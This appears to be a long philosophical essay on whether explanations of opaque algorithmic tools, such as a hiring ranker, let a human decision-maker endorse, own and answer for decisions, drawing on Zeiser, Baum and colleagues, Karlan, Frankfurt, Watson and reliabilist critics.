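# Explanations and the ownership of decisions made with opaque algorithms

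## Opaque systems, explanations and what it means to own a decision

Employers, lenders, hospitals and courts increasingly make decisions about people with the help of software whose workings its users cannot follow. In a typical case, a recruiter has one post to fill and more applications than she can read, so she uses a tool that ranks the applicants and recommends the promising ones. She has to sign the rejections, but she understands the tool only in general terms. She cannot tell how it weighs work experience against education, or how an applicant's stated commitment to diversity affects the result.

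Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, calls this recruiter Susan and lists what she would have looked for had she read everything herself: a balance of men and women, though she would sometimes put team spirit or a specialist skill first, and a good work ethic without workaholism. Had she applied those standards, the decision would clearly have been hers. When she works from the ranked list, it is less clear whose decision it is. The question is whether an explanation of the ranking could let Susan endorse the rejections, that is, understand the values and reasons behind them and accept them on reflection. If so, she would own the decision, in that it would reflect her own value judgments and she could defend it. It might then also be fair to hold her accountable for it, though that does not follow automatically.

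Susan is the decision-maker, the person who uses the output and formally makes the decision. The applicant is the affected person. Their interests are different but easily confused. An applicant who learns that two more years of experience would have secured an interview can act on that, but Susan may learn nothing from it about whether those two years ought to matter.

### Opacity

A system is opaque when people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow how the system gets from one to the other. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) starts from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys that makes opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is opaque to someone at a given time if they do not then know all the elements of it that bear on knowledge. The same tool can therefore be opaque to the applicant, clear to its programmer and partly clear to Susan.

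Sometimes the cause of opacity is secrecy. A bank tells a customer only that "the system has decided", although it could find out the reasons. Müller calls this shallow opacity and points out that it is not specific to AI. Recruiters can also face it when a vendor keeps its scoring rules confidential.

Publishing the rules would end secrecy but do much less to make a complex system understandable. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), lack of technical training is only part of that problem, and even a person competent to understand a model in principle may fail in practice because the model has too many connections and weights for anyone to go through.

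Machine learning adds a further difficulty because nobody writes the rules of a learned system line by line. The software adjusts numerical weights until its outputs fit past data, and it can come to rely on features that no one specified, such as an unnamed mixture of job titles, gaps between jobs and turns of phrase. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* observes that people may not even know which parts of the finished program come from human input, which follow logically from that input, and which the software picked up statistically. This opacity affects experts as well as users, and Müller argues that in some cases, termed deep opacity, experts could not remove it even with their best efforts. In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, Gim draws a related distinction between seeing how a system computes and knowing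 what it has learned, and argues that many current methods help with the computation but leave the learned structure substantially unresolved.

Müller argues that opacity matters to decision-makers because of what people want when they ask "why?". Someone refused credit by a bank wants reasons that justify the refusal, and an account of what caused it is not enough. The demand is really on the humans who use the system, who should be able to explain the decisions they base on it. The software would need far more moral autonomy than anyone now credits it with before it could explain its own reasoning.

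### Automation and decision support

Under full automation the output takes effect directly, whereas under decision support the system informs or recommends and a human makes the final decision. Zeiser further divides decision support into prescriptive and descriptive systems. Prescriptive systems recommend a course of action, as Susan's does, while descriptive systems supply information, for instance that a mole is potentially cancerous, and leave the user to decide what to do.

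In practice the line between automation and support is hard to hold. During 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, contacted 37 employers that seemed likely to be using automated hiring tools. Most thought it unlikely that they were automating decisions. The ICO's *Introduction* to its report on the exercise records a different conclusion: 16 of them probably were. (The ICO had gone looking for likely users, so 16 in 37 is no estimate for employers at large.)

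The ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that scores every candidate red, amber or green, and a manager trained to review all the scores. She concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those red rejections as automated decisions, even though she clicked the button. It contrasts her with a recruiter who goes through every score and every set of responses, and weighs the tool's recommendation against CVs and other material before deciding. For human involvement to be meaningful, the person must have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. So a manager may exercise her own judgment on one applicant and merely pass on the tool's recommendation for the next.

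*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining where in a hiring process decisions are made. When the system's ranking sets the cut-off, a human still makes a real choice among the remaining candidates, but that choice doesn't cover the people below the cut-off, whom no human has looked at. Explaining to Susan why her five finalists ranked highly would not make the other rejections her decisions.

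Workers' needs also depend on the system's role in the decision. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes healthcare cases in which the system assisted clinicians, who kept the final say, and finance cases in which it acted more as an arbiter. A worker who must account for a decision the system has already made needs an explanation for a different purpose from a clinician who is still deciding. Even where a person has the final say, the organisation may expect her to begin from the system's recommendation, which one worker called "the starting point".

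### Kinds of explanation

Most explanations of opaque systems are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the fact. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a review of experiments on explainable AI (XAI), describes the common types. Feature attribution shows how much each input contributed to an output, so Susan might see that eight years of experience raised a score and a gap between jobs lowered it. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different output, such as one more qualification turning an amber score green. An example-based explanation shows comparable cases from the data, here perhaps a few earlier applicants whom the tool scored similarly.

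Users can read some models directly, such as a short points table or a simple linear formula, and in those cases the model itself is the explanation.

Language models can also give a written rationale, a few sentences of free text that justify the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which deals with tools for fact-checkers, discusses such rationales alongside attribution, which here means highlighting the words that contributed most to the system's verdict. Readers must work out for themselves why the highlighted words matter, whereas a rationale also gives a reason. However, a rationale can be persuasive without being faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what the system actually relied on, and readers cannot judge it by how sensible the text sounds.

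An explanation may also concern a single output or the whole system. Zeiser thinks both kinds are useful to decision-makers. A general account of what the tool favours helps when they start using it, and a more concrete explanation helps with each recommendation they receive.

### Motivating and normative reasons

The claim that an explanation gives Susan "the reasons" for a ranking is ambiguous, because reasons can be motivating or normative. A motivating reason is the consideration that actually led someone to a decision. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the decision, whether or not anyone acted on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, but she introduces it because it will benefit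 her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If a parliamentary committee asked her to justify the tax, she could give a sound argument about children's health without revealing why she acted.

People can also have reasons that play no part in their decisions. Derek Parfit points out that someone who jumps into a canal without noticing that it has frozen over has a reason not to jump.

Suppose Susan rejects an applicant because the score is red. The score is her motivating reason. The applicant may also lack a licence that the job requires. That would be an excellent normative reason for the rejection, but it played no part in her decision if she never noticed it. An explanation might bring the missing licence to her attention in time for her to act on it. Or she might learn of it only afterwards, and use it to defend a decision she had already made on other grounds.

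Some reasons also explain an action without counting in its favour. The fact that Othello believes Desdemona unfaithful explains why he kills her, but does not favour killing her. Feature attributions seem to give reasons of this kind. They can show that a gap between jobs lowered the score, but not whether such a gap should count against anybody. Zeiser takes up this point from Ghassemi and colleagues, who made it about heat maps, which colour the regions of an image that influenced an output. A heat map doesn't show whether it was reasonable for the model to rely on those regions, which is what the user needs to know.

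### Attributability, answerability and accountability

"Responsible" is also ambiguous. Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains. An action is attributable to an agent when it expresses what she values and so reveals something about her. She is accountable for it when others can fairly blame, praise or sanction her. Because blame and sanctions harm people, accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that a full theory needs a third conception, answerability. Zeiser calls an agent answerable if she can explain and justify her conduct to others.

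Being accountable for a decision, having it express your own judgment, and being able to explain it don't always go together. A manager who takes the blame for an employee's decision is accountable for it, but the decision expresses the employee's judgment rather than her own, and she may not know the reasons for it. Someone who relied on an opaque system can be unable to justify the result and still deserve blame for negligence. Conversely, in a hypothetical case from Susan Wolf, JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, grows up to be just as cruel and wholeheartedly approves of his own cruelty. His acts express his values exactly, but Wolf argues that it may be unfair to hold him responsible, since his upbringing left him unable to see that those acts are wrong.

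Smith (2012) rejects the threefold division in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same title. Smith argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On this view, accountability is answerability in cases where someone has violated an obligation to others, and attributability alone is not a form of responsibility. Part of the disagreement with Zeiser is over the word "answerable". Smith calls a person answerable for something if it makes sense to ask her to justify it, because it reflects her judgment of reasons, even if she does not have those reasons consciously in mind. Zeiser asks whether she can actually justify it. Susan could be answerable in Smith's sense for trusting the tool, yet unable to say why one applicant came out below another. Whoever is right about the theory, "who is to blame?", "whose decision was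 it?" and "who can justify it?" are different questions, and relying on a tool to assess applicants makes it more likely that their answers will differ.

Owning a decision requires both attributability and answerability. When a tool's values shape the outcome and the decision-maker has not endorsed them, Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. The decision-maker can still be accountable despite the gap, so a signature is weak evidence of ownership. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) notes that a company's records may identify who signed without recording the grounds that person accepted. It holds that an executive who authorises an action must know the relevant uncertainty and have an effective opportunity to change, limit or refuse what the system proposes. She need not be able to reconstruct every operation of the model, which would be infeasible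 and might not tell her much.

### What an explanation might do for a decision-maker

An explanation might raise Susan's trust in the tool, improve the accuracy of her decisions, give her reasons, or make the decisions hers. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for another.

Trust is useful only where the system deserves it, so the goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reviews earlier studies suggesting that attributions and examples did little to help people judge whether a claim was true, but could lead them to follow a system's advice even when it was demonstrably wrong.

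Haag pooled 27 articles and found that people given both advice and explanations were more accurate on average than people with no support, but that the explanations added little to the advice alone. These were classification tasks, in which people choose among predefined options and the researcher can mark the choice right or wrong. Many of Susan's decisions can't be marked this way. Even a large gain in accuracy wouldn't settle whether she owns her decisions, because a recruiter who copied a flawless tool's answers would score perfectly without exercising any judgment of her own.

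Supplying reasons is different again, and it may well lower trust. An explanation that reveals a heavy penalty for career breaks gives Susan a reason to reject the ranking. But an explanation can also give her respectable reasons to offer an applicant, even though those reasons influenced neither the tool nor her. Like the finance minister, she then has a sound argument that is not why she acted.

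The decision becomes hers only if she understands what the ranking favours and accepts that she would favour the same in such a case. Her reporting on a questionnaire that she feels responsible would not establish this, since people can feel responsible for a choice they merely passed on. Stronger evidence would be that she overrides the ranking whenever the explanation reveals a weighting she rejects, and can say what is wrong with that weighting.

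## Arguments that a decision-maker needs an explanation to own the decision

Suppose Susan learns from an explanation what the ranking favours, and she accepts it. Whether this makes the rejections hers depends on what accepting it involves. Philosophers debated that question long before software ranked job applicants, because they wanted to know when a desire or an action is truly a person's own.

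### Endorsement

Harry Frankfurt argued in a 1971 essay, reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson 1982), that people have desires about their own desires. The important ones are second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to move her to act. Two drug addicts may have the same craving and both give in to it. One wants his wish to abstain to move him, so when he gives in he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which desire moves him.

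Watson objected that a desire about a desire is just another desire, so it has no special authority. On his account, a person's standpoint consists of her values, the ends and principles she would state in a calm and honest moment and be willing to defend. For example, a squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet but see no value in doing it.

In *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures first given in 1992, Korsgaard (2024) argues that every action done for a reason involves endorsement. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act, and it is one only if they still endorse it after reflecting. What they endorse depends on their practical identity, a description under which they value themselves and find their actions worth doing. A person may think of herself as a friend, a member of a religion or, in Susan's case,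 a recruiter who treats applicants fairly.

On these accounts, a person's endorsement can be careless or engineered by somebody else. Frankfurt concedes that a person may form second-order volitions without serious thought. Watson points out that the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a conditioned population, might want exactly the desires their rulers gave them, and he admits that the account based on values has the same difficulty. One reply adds a condition about how the person acquired her attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin at first held that identifying with a motive is not enough if other people's influence was so decisive that we would hesitate to call the choice the person's own. John Christman asks whether she would reject the desire if she reflected on how she acquired it. The condition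 matters for Susan because she may have learned her standards from the tool. After a year of rankings with unbroken careers at the top, she may sincerely prefer them.

### Values built into a tool

Zeiser applies the idea of endorsement to decision support. The attributability gap depends on three conditions holding together:

1. The tool presupposes certain values.
2. Those values significantly influence the outcome.
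3. The decision-maker has not endorsed them as her own.

Susan's tool meets all three. It weighs work experience against education, and any such weighting amounts to a judgment about what makes a good employee. The weighting helps decide who ranks highest, but Susan cannot see it, so she has had no chance to accept or reject it. The tool may use correct facts about every applicant and still evaluate them differently from Susan, so Zeiser treats the gap as a separate problem from over-reliance on faulty advice.

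But suppose that the tool happens to weigh everything just as Susan would. Zeiser holds that this agreement is not enough, and that the decision expresses her agency only if she had actual insight into what the tool treats as valuable. Zeiser's brief argument draws on an intuition that Zheng describes in writing about implicit bias: we judge a person differently depending on whether she would endorse the bias's influence on her if she knew of it. Taken alone, that test seems to favour Susan, since she would endorse the tool's values if she saw them. But an implicit bias is already part of the biased person's psychology, whereas the tool's weights came from a vendor and its data. If the vendor changed them overnight, Susan would go on signing the rejections even if the new weights conflicted with her values. Frankfurt similarly observes that a person can sense that she lacks freedom of the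 will even when her desires match what she wants them to be, if she knows that the match is "only a happy chance".

Each of Zeiser's three remedies is meant to remove one of the conditions. The most direct is to let the decision-maker endorse the tool's values, which requires that she can find out what they are. Answerability helps because a person who can justify a decision with reasons has some assurance that its values are hers. For this purpose, Zeiser prefers a model that users can read directly to a post-hoc explanation. The values in some tools are especially hard to find out. For example, Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on physicians' past treatment choices for breast cancer patients. The network gives each possible therapy a probability, which a doctor can read as a recommendation. An explanation might identify the patient's age as the most influential input, but the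 doctor would not learn from it what the earlier physicians thought justified the treatment, and those physicians may not have agreed.

Understanding the tool does not help Susan much if she finds that she disagrees with it. The remedy then is to let her customize it. Zeiser uses Gal's classification of assistants, which runs from those that carry out preferences the user states, through those that offer a menu, to those that predict her preferences from data about her. Stated or selected preferences serve ownership best, because the user knows what they are. Designing a tool around values that its stakeholders generally share would not be enough, since individual decision-makers differ. But customization assumes that Susan has fixed weights to enter, when in fact she sometimes puts team spirit ahead of gender balance and sometimes doesn't, depending on the team and the candidates. A slider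 would force her to set the weights in advance, although she now decides them case by case.

The third remedy is to have the tool supply only facts, not value judgments, as a descriptive system for assessing moles would. Zeiser argues that such tools still involve values. Someone has to decide what the system should detect, which data to collect and whether the output should meet some standard of fairness. Someone also has to decide how strong the signs must be before the system flags a mole, and so how many false alarms to accept for each cancer caught. Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs made most of their errors on women with darker skin. Zeiser follows the philosopher Justin Biddle in arguing that there was no value-neutral way to repair the data, because any repair depends on a view about which differences between people matter.

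Zeiser concludes that a decision based on such a tool can be more or less attributable to the doctor. How carefully people establish the facts before acting also expresses what they value, Zeiser points out, and a clinician can be thorough with a tool only if she understands how it bears on her thoroughness. But clinicians also rely on published trials and colleagues' reports, which contain other people's value judgments, and nobody thinks this makes their decisions someone else's. Zeiser accepts that some outsourcing of this kind is unavoidable. Machine learning is said to be worse than ordinary science in this respect because its developers often choose features by intuition and leave no method for others to inspect. That seems a good reason for concern about poorly documented tools. For other tools, a great deal depends on which influences are "significant", and Zeiser offers no measure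 of that.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's standard of meaningful human control addresses part of the problem at the design stage. Its tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. Its tracing condition requires some human along the chain to understand the system well enough and be willing to take responsibility for how it performs. A hiring tool could meet both conditions without making the rejections Susan's. It might respond to competence and fairness, and the company's head of recruitment might understand it and answer for it, but its weights could still differ from Susan's. Zeiser cites Veluwenkamp's observation that the standard does not specify whether a system should track the motivating reasons of particular people or normative reasons that hold for everyone. Only tracking particular people's motivating reasons would bring the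 tool closer to its user's values.

### Knowing what one is doing

In 2004 Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does, because nobody had enough control over its behaviour or enough knowledge of it. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue from this gap that one particular kind of explanation is needed. They use "responsibility" to mean accountability, so their conclusion differs slightly from Zeiser's, but they say much more about what the explanation must contain.

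In their example, Herbert is a human resources manager and April, a Black woman, is a job applicant. A fully automated system ranks April last, perhaps because of her race and gender, and she drops out of the process. They argue that it would be better if someone were responsible for this, partly because a person who may have to take the blame has an incentive to decide carefully. They also appeal to justice. People built and deployed the system that harmed April, so she should not be left like the victim of a natural disaster, with nobody to be angry with.

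The system's developer or buyer can be responsible only indirectly, through some earlier fault, and often there is no such fault to find. So many people contribute to a hiring system that the harm may not be traceable to any of them. The bias may appear only for unusual combinations of characteristics, and the developers may lack the data on protected groups that would reveal it. They may even have built the least biased system possible, in which case they did nothing wrong, although it still treats a few applicants unfairly. Baum and colleagues conclude that in many high-stakes cases a human should stay in the loop, see each recommendation and make the decision. They allow exceptions where there is no time for a handover, as in some emergencies with self-driving cars, and where little is at stake, as with film recommendations.

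Putting Herbert in the loop supplies someone to blame, but blaming him is fair only if he meets the epistemic condition on responsibility, which requires that a person be in a position to know what she is doing under the description that matters. Someone who turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes her neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not directly responsible for the electrocution. Suppose Herbert follows the ranking of an accredited system that he justifiably believes to be unbiased. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for discriminating.

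If an explanation shows that race and gender lowered April's score, Herbert knows that following the ranking would discriminate against her. If it lists her university, hobbies and postcode, he may recognise that the university is historically Black and the neighbourhood mainly Black, and check how the system rates similar applicants. He needs some background knowledge to become suspicious. Baum and colleagues claim only that explanations make it easier to meet the condition.

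The argument makes Herbert's innocence depend on the accreditation. Dina Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, takes a stricter view. A person might have to decide whether to take home an unseen animal that a classifier with a high reported success rate labels as very probably a dog. If the classifier has learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them in its pictures, a wolf photographed on grass may pass as a dog. Babushkina argues that a responsible decision-maker has a duty to evaluate her reasons before acting on an output. Unless someone has deceived or forced her, she is free and able to look for relevant information, and may be to blame for her own ignorance. If Babushkina is right, a Herbert without the assurance of accreditation could be accountable for acting on a ranking precisely because it was unexplained. Accountability is therefore a less secure basis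 for demanding explanations than ownership is.

### A disagreement between Herbert and the system

In Baum and colleagues' second argument, Herbert has read the ten leading applications himself and placed April in the top three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale and a useful foreign language, and she has worked abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three and gives no explanation. Herbert's reasons are good, but he is not sure enough of them to ignore contrary evidence.

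He might be right, and the ranking might reflect a bug or a bias. Or the system might have detected something he missed, for example that people with her combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Baum and colleagues say that because he cannot tell which is true, keeping April would be as arbitrary as dropping her. He risks wronging her if he drops her and harming the company if he keeps her. Even if Herbert wanted to sabotage the company, he would not know which choice would do it.

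They argue that this creates a dilemma. The recommendation adds nothing if it agrees with what Herbert already thinks. It could be useful only when it disagrees and he is open to persuasion, but then the lack of an explanation undermines his understanding of what he is doing.

Both halves seem overstated. Agreement from a source that reached its result independently is some evidence that Herbert is right. And deferring need not be arbitrary if he knows that the system has been right more often than he has in such disputes. Baum and colleagues grant the point about track records, but reply that the two records may be equally good, and that in hiring it is hard to establish whether anyone picked the best applicant. Whether a good enough record could make explanations unnecessary is a larger dispute. But even if Herbert defers reasonably and can say why he trusted the system, he still can't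 say what counted against April.

To settle his disagreement with the system on its merits, Herbert needs what Baum and colleagues call a reason explanation, which identifies the considerations behind the recommendation and gives the role and strength of each. It lets him find out whether the disagreement is one of fact or one of relation. In a disagreement of fact, the system's data might show less work experience than Herbert believed April had, which he can check. In a disagreement of relation, Herbert accepts the facts the system used but differs from it on how they bear on the decision.

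They illustrate disagreements of relation with a bribe. April's mother paid to get her into Yale, and Herbert and the system both have this information. In the system's ranking, the bribe cancels the Yale degree as a reason to hire April and also counts against her as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert agrees that it cancels the degree, but he has low moral character and thinks a rich family willing to pay bribes would be an asset to the company. A counterfactual explanation would show him that the system would have recommended April without the bribe. He still could not tell whether the bribe cancelled the degree, which he accepts, counted against her in its own right, which he rejects, or did both. A reason explanation shows him exactly where he and the system disagree. He is then responsible for the decision whether he reconsiders or overrules the ranking in favour of family connections.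 Overruling it would be a bad decision, but it would be fully his own.

It is less clear that a learned system has reasons of the kind this requires. Baum and colleagues deliberately define a motivating reason thinly, as any information that plays a certain role in determining the output. They suggest that a simpler model, built to imitate the original on similar inputs, could supply explanations of this form. But the numbers inside a neural network may not divide neatly into reasons, cancelled reasons and weights. If they don't, someone has to interpret the system's behaviour in those terms, and Herbert could end up weighing the interpreter's reasons while believing they are the system's.

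### Acting on one's own ideals

Karlan's *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making* also focuses on the decision-maker, but more on whether she stays true to herself than on whether she can take the blame. Following David Brink, Karlan calls a decision authentic when the person acts on ideals that she reflectively and sincerely accepts at the time. Authenticity differs from autonomy, since people can freely choose to betray their own ideals.

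Karlan considers Hallie, a hiring manager who wants a qualified candidate and a fair search. More than 250 people apply, an algorithmic filter reduces them to 15, and Hallie interviews six. The person she hires does well. But studies have found that identical CVs attract more interest under white-sounding male names, and Karlan thinks filters trained on past hiring probably repeat the pattern. If this one does, Hallie has broken her commitment to fairness without knowing it. When she asks the vendor how the filter works, she learns that it is a business secret. Karlan compares this with a case in which a human assistant replaces the filter. Hallie notices something odd about the assistant's selection and asks about it. The assistant says that the company wants the "right kind of people", and Hallie, appalled, discards the selection. In this second case, she could act on her values because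 she could ask for reasons and get them.

In another version of the case, Hallie does not care about fairness and is happy with the assistant's answer. Her decision is then authentic, but Karlan doubts that it has any other merit. As with Herbert and the bribe, a decision can be one's own without being good.

Karlan and Zeiser appear to disagree about cases in which an opaque tool matches its user's values by luck. Karlan describes a doctor, Dahlia, who is committed to respecting her patients' wishes. One patient is unconscious and has no reachable family, so Dahlia consults a hypothetical program that predicts patients' preferences, and on its advice she performs an aggressive treatment. The patient wakes and says that she would have refused. Dahlia is blameless, but Karlan considers her decision inauthentic because it conflicted with her commitment, whether or not she could have known.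 By the same reasoning, if Hallie's filter had happened to be fair, her search would seem to have been authentic, even though she had no idea how the filter worked. On Karlan's approach, an explanation is valuable because it makes a mismatch less likely. Zeiser would still find a gap in Hallie's case, because Zeiser treats insight into the tool's values as part of owning the decision. Dahlia's case also suggests that explanations have limits, since the program would have been wrong about this patient even if Dahlia had understood perfectly how it predicts the wishes of similar patients.

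Karlan identifies four features of a decision that make inauthenticity more likely. One is a moderate degree of algorithmic help. The problem does not arise without any help, and with too much, as in high-speed trading, there is hardly a human decision left. The others are the opacity of the algorithm, the complexity of the problem and the user's lack of relevant knowledge. These features are not fully independent, since complexity matters mainly because it leads people to rely on the tool. Hallie's situation has all four.

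The simplest of Karlan's three solutions is to avoid using opaque algorithms. That is sensible for someone choosing a career, who can talk to friends and family instead of trusting the first page of search results, but it is not much use to a manager with 250 CVs. Another is to use explainable systems or, better still, interpretable ones, since using a second model to explain the first adds uncertainty. The last is second-order knowledge, which is knowledge about a type of algorithm and its effects that doesn't require seeing inside it. Hallie could learn that CV filters often do badly in fairness audits and treat her shortlist with caution. Such knowledge cannot confirm that this filter matches her values, and Karlan recommends combining all three solutions. Still, it can serve some of the purposes that explanations serve in the other arguments. An audit could show Hallie that a filter is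 unfair sooner than fifteen separate explanations of why fifteen people passed it.

Karlan also raises the possibility that if Hallie relies on the filter for long enough, she will lose touch with her own view of what makes a candidate good. In the extreme case, the filter would be the only thing she values in this area. That would undermine every test of endorsement, because she would have no other values to compare its output with.

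### Understanding without endorsement

Suppose that a clear explanation shows Susan that her tool deducts points for career breaks. She thinks this is wrong, but it is Friday afternoon and she signs anyway. She understands the relevant value as well as anyone could, but she has not endorsed it. She is like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who knows exactly what is moving him and wishes that something else were. Unlike the addict, Susan could have refused, so she is probably more to blame than if she had never read the explanation.

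Susan must endorse the deduction as well as understand it. By Watson's notion of valuing, she endorses it if she would defend it, in a cool moment, as a fair thing to count against an applicant. This standard is more demanding than Frankfurt's later account of identification and fits the case better. Frankfurt described identification roughly as satisfaction with one's motives and an absence of "restlessness or resistance". That may be reasonable for desires that are already a person's own, but a tired recruiter can read about a vendor's weighting and feel no resistance to it because she isn't thinking about it.

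A person can also endorse something without understanding it. In a footnote, Frankfurt imagines someone who admires another person so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves that person, without knowing what it is. Some users may feel this way about a tool with a good reputation. They wholeheartedly endorse the source of the advice but could not say which values come with it.

### Endorsing a tool as a policy

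Nobody can reflect on 250 rejections one at a time, but an example from Korsgaard suggests that Susan cannot own them all just by endorsing the tool once, as a policy. A lawyer whose rich client has left his money to medical research finds a later, valid will that leaves it to a worthless nephew. She could suppress it and nobody would know. She disapproves of injustice, but as a follower of David Hume she believes that she disapproves only because unjust acts *generally* do harm, and this one would do good. Her approval of justice as a general disposition therefore gives her no reason to act justly here. Korsgaard concludes that people have to be able to endorse the particular motives on which they act as well as the dispositions behind them.

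Susan is in the lawyer's position if she approves of the tool because it usually finds good people. She approves of a general tendency, so her approval does not extend to the rejection of an applicant whom the tool has plainly misjudged. She cannot tell that applicant that the rejection was right because most other rejections were.

Susan's position is better if she knows the weights and accepts them as reasons that apply to each applicant. The tool then does quickly what she would have done slowly, and requiring her to deliberate afresh each time would be excessive. People often act well from settled habits, and Frankfurt allows that a person's conduct may conform to her higher-order volitions without any forethought. But a rule she accepts in general, such as a deduction for career breaks, may look indefensible when an applicant took the break to nurse a dying parent. On Baum and colleagues'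 point about descriptions, Susan can own the decision to adopt the ranking and the rejection of people with a certain kind of record. She does not own the rejection of this applicant for having nursed a parent unless she was in a position to notice that the deduction amounted to this. So a policy can cover the routine cases if she has some way of spotting the exceptions, which a general account of the tool will not give her.

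### Explanations that follow a recommendation

Most systems show the explanation with the recommendation or after it. The decision-maker therefore learns the answer before she considers the reasons for it, and she may talk herself into accepting them. Watson describes how a strong desire can similarly colour a person's judgment, so that its object seems worthwhile only while the desire lasts. A name at the top of a list might have the same effect. Susan reads that the top candidate has spent eight years at one firm, finds this impressive, and approves. Had the candidate been ranked fortieth, she might have taken those eight years as a lack of initiative.

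This argument is psychological, and experiments are needed to determine how often people rationalize in this way. It does not show that explanations given after a recommendation are useless for ownership, since people often find good reasons for something another person suggested, and the decision is still theirs. Christman's condition offers a way to distinguish the cases. If Susan would withdraw her approval on learning that she formed it only because of the ranking, it was a rationalization. It is her own judgment, even if the ranking prompted it, if she would stand by it and would say the same of a low-ranked candidate with the same record.

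Whether the explanation comes before or after the act also matters. Babushkina stresses that a decision, unlike an action, can still be revised, so a person can distance herself from a course she judges to be wrong and not carry it out. An explanation can help Susan do this only if she reads it before she sends the rejections.

Herbert was unusually well placed to compare the system's ranking with his own view, because he had read the applications and chosen his three candidates before he saw it. Susan had 250 applicants for one post, so she could do the same only for a sample.

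## Arguments that accuracy or a separate justification is enough

Some philosophers deny that a decision-maker has to know how an opaque system works. One group thinks she needs only a system with a good enough record. Herbert, for example, could not tell why the system left April out of its top three, but he might have deferred to it simply because it had been right so often before. Another group thinks she needs reasons for the decision, but that these can differ from whatever produced the system's output.

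### Reliability

Doctors prescribe lithium although neither they nor researchers can explain why it works. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, takes this example from Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that medicine often relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors use them because tests show that they help. London concluded that doctors should also decide whether to use an opaque diagnostic system based on its accuracy. Where the causes of disease are poorly understood, a hospital that prefers an explainable but less accurate system will miss some diagnoses and send other patients for needless tests.

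One weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a model's accuracy in one place may be poor evidence of its accuracy in another. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, includes the reply that drug trial results usually carry over to other settings, whereas a model can do much worse in another hospital in the same city because the patients or the data differ.

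In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma based the argument on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. For example, people trust their eyesight without knowing optics. On Durán and Jongsma's version, computational reliabilism, a doctor can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose because a reliable system recommended it.

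People who make these arguments require more of a reliable system than a high test score. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, quotes Durán's indicators of reliability, which include formal methods, performance measures, the competence of experts and the research culture behind the system. A program that scored people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well in a test but would fail this standard, because experts have good grounds to think that the shape of a face does not predict crime.

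In a 2020 paper, Maya Krishnan considered three reasons for wanting explanations and found none of them compelling. The first is that decision-makers may lack justification without an explanation, but she argued that the system's reliability supplies it. The second is that the system may discriminate. She replied that people can find discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, and can often correct it without seeing inside the system. The third is that people need to combine their own judgment with the system's output. Krishnan argued that to do this they need to know which features the system considered, but a list of features is already a partial explanation, so her reply concedes part of the point.

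These arguments matter most if opaque systems are more accurate. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. If a readable model is just as accurate, London's argument gives no reason to prefer an opaque one.

A system is also reliable only at a particular task. Detecting broken bones is a hardly controversial task, and a doctor who relies on a program to do it adopts few of anyone else's values. But suppose Susan's tool predicts with 90% accuracy which applicants will get high ratings from their managers after a year. If those managers mark people down for taking parental leave, the tool is reliable at something Susan would reject, and she could not learn this from its track record, however long.

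Even when a decision-maker accepts the task of justifying a decision, relying on the algorithm's record endorses the algorithm as a policy. The record doesn't show that the particular decision was good. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines that the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient. A nurse who asks why would not accept that it must have been a good decision because the best surgeon made it.

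### Correct by luck

Someone who looks at a stopped clock at the minute it happens to show will believe the right time, and will have good reason to if the clock has worked for years. Most philosophers deny that she knows the time, because she could easily have been wrong. Many of them therefore hold that knowledge requires safety, which means that a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false.

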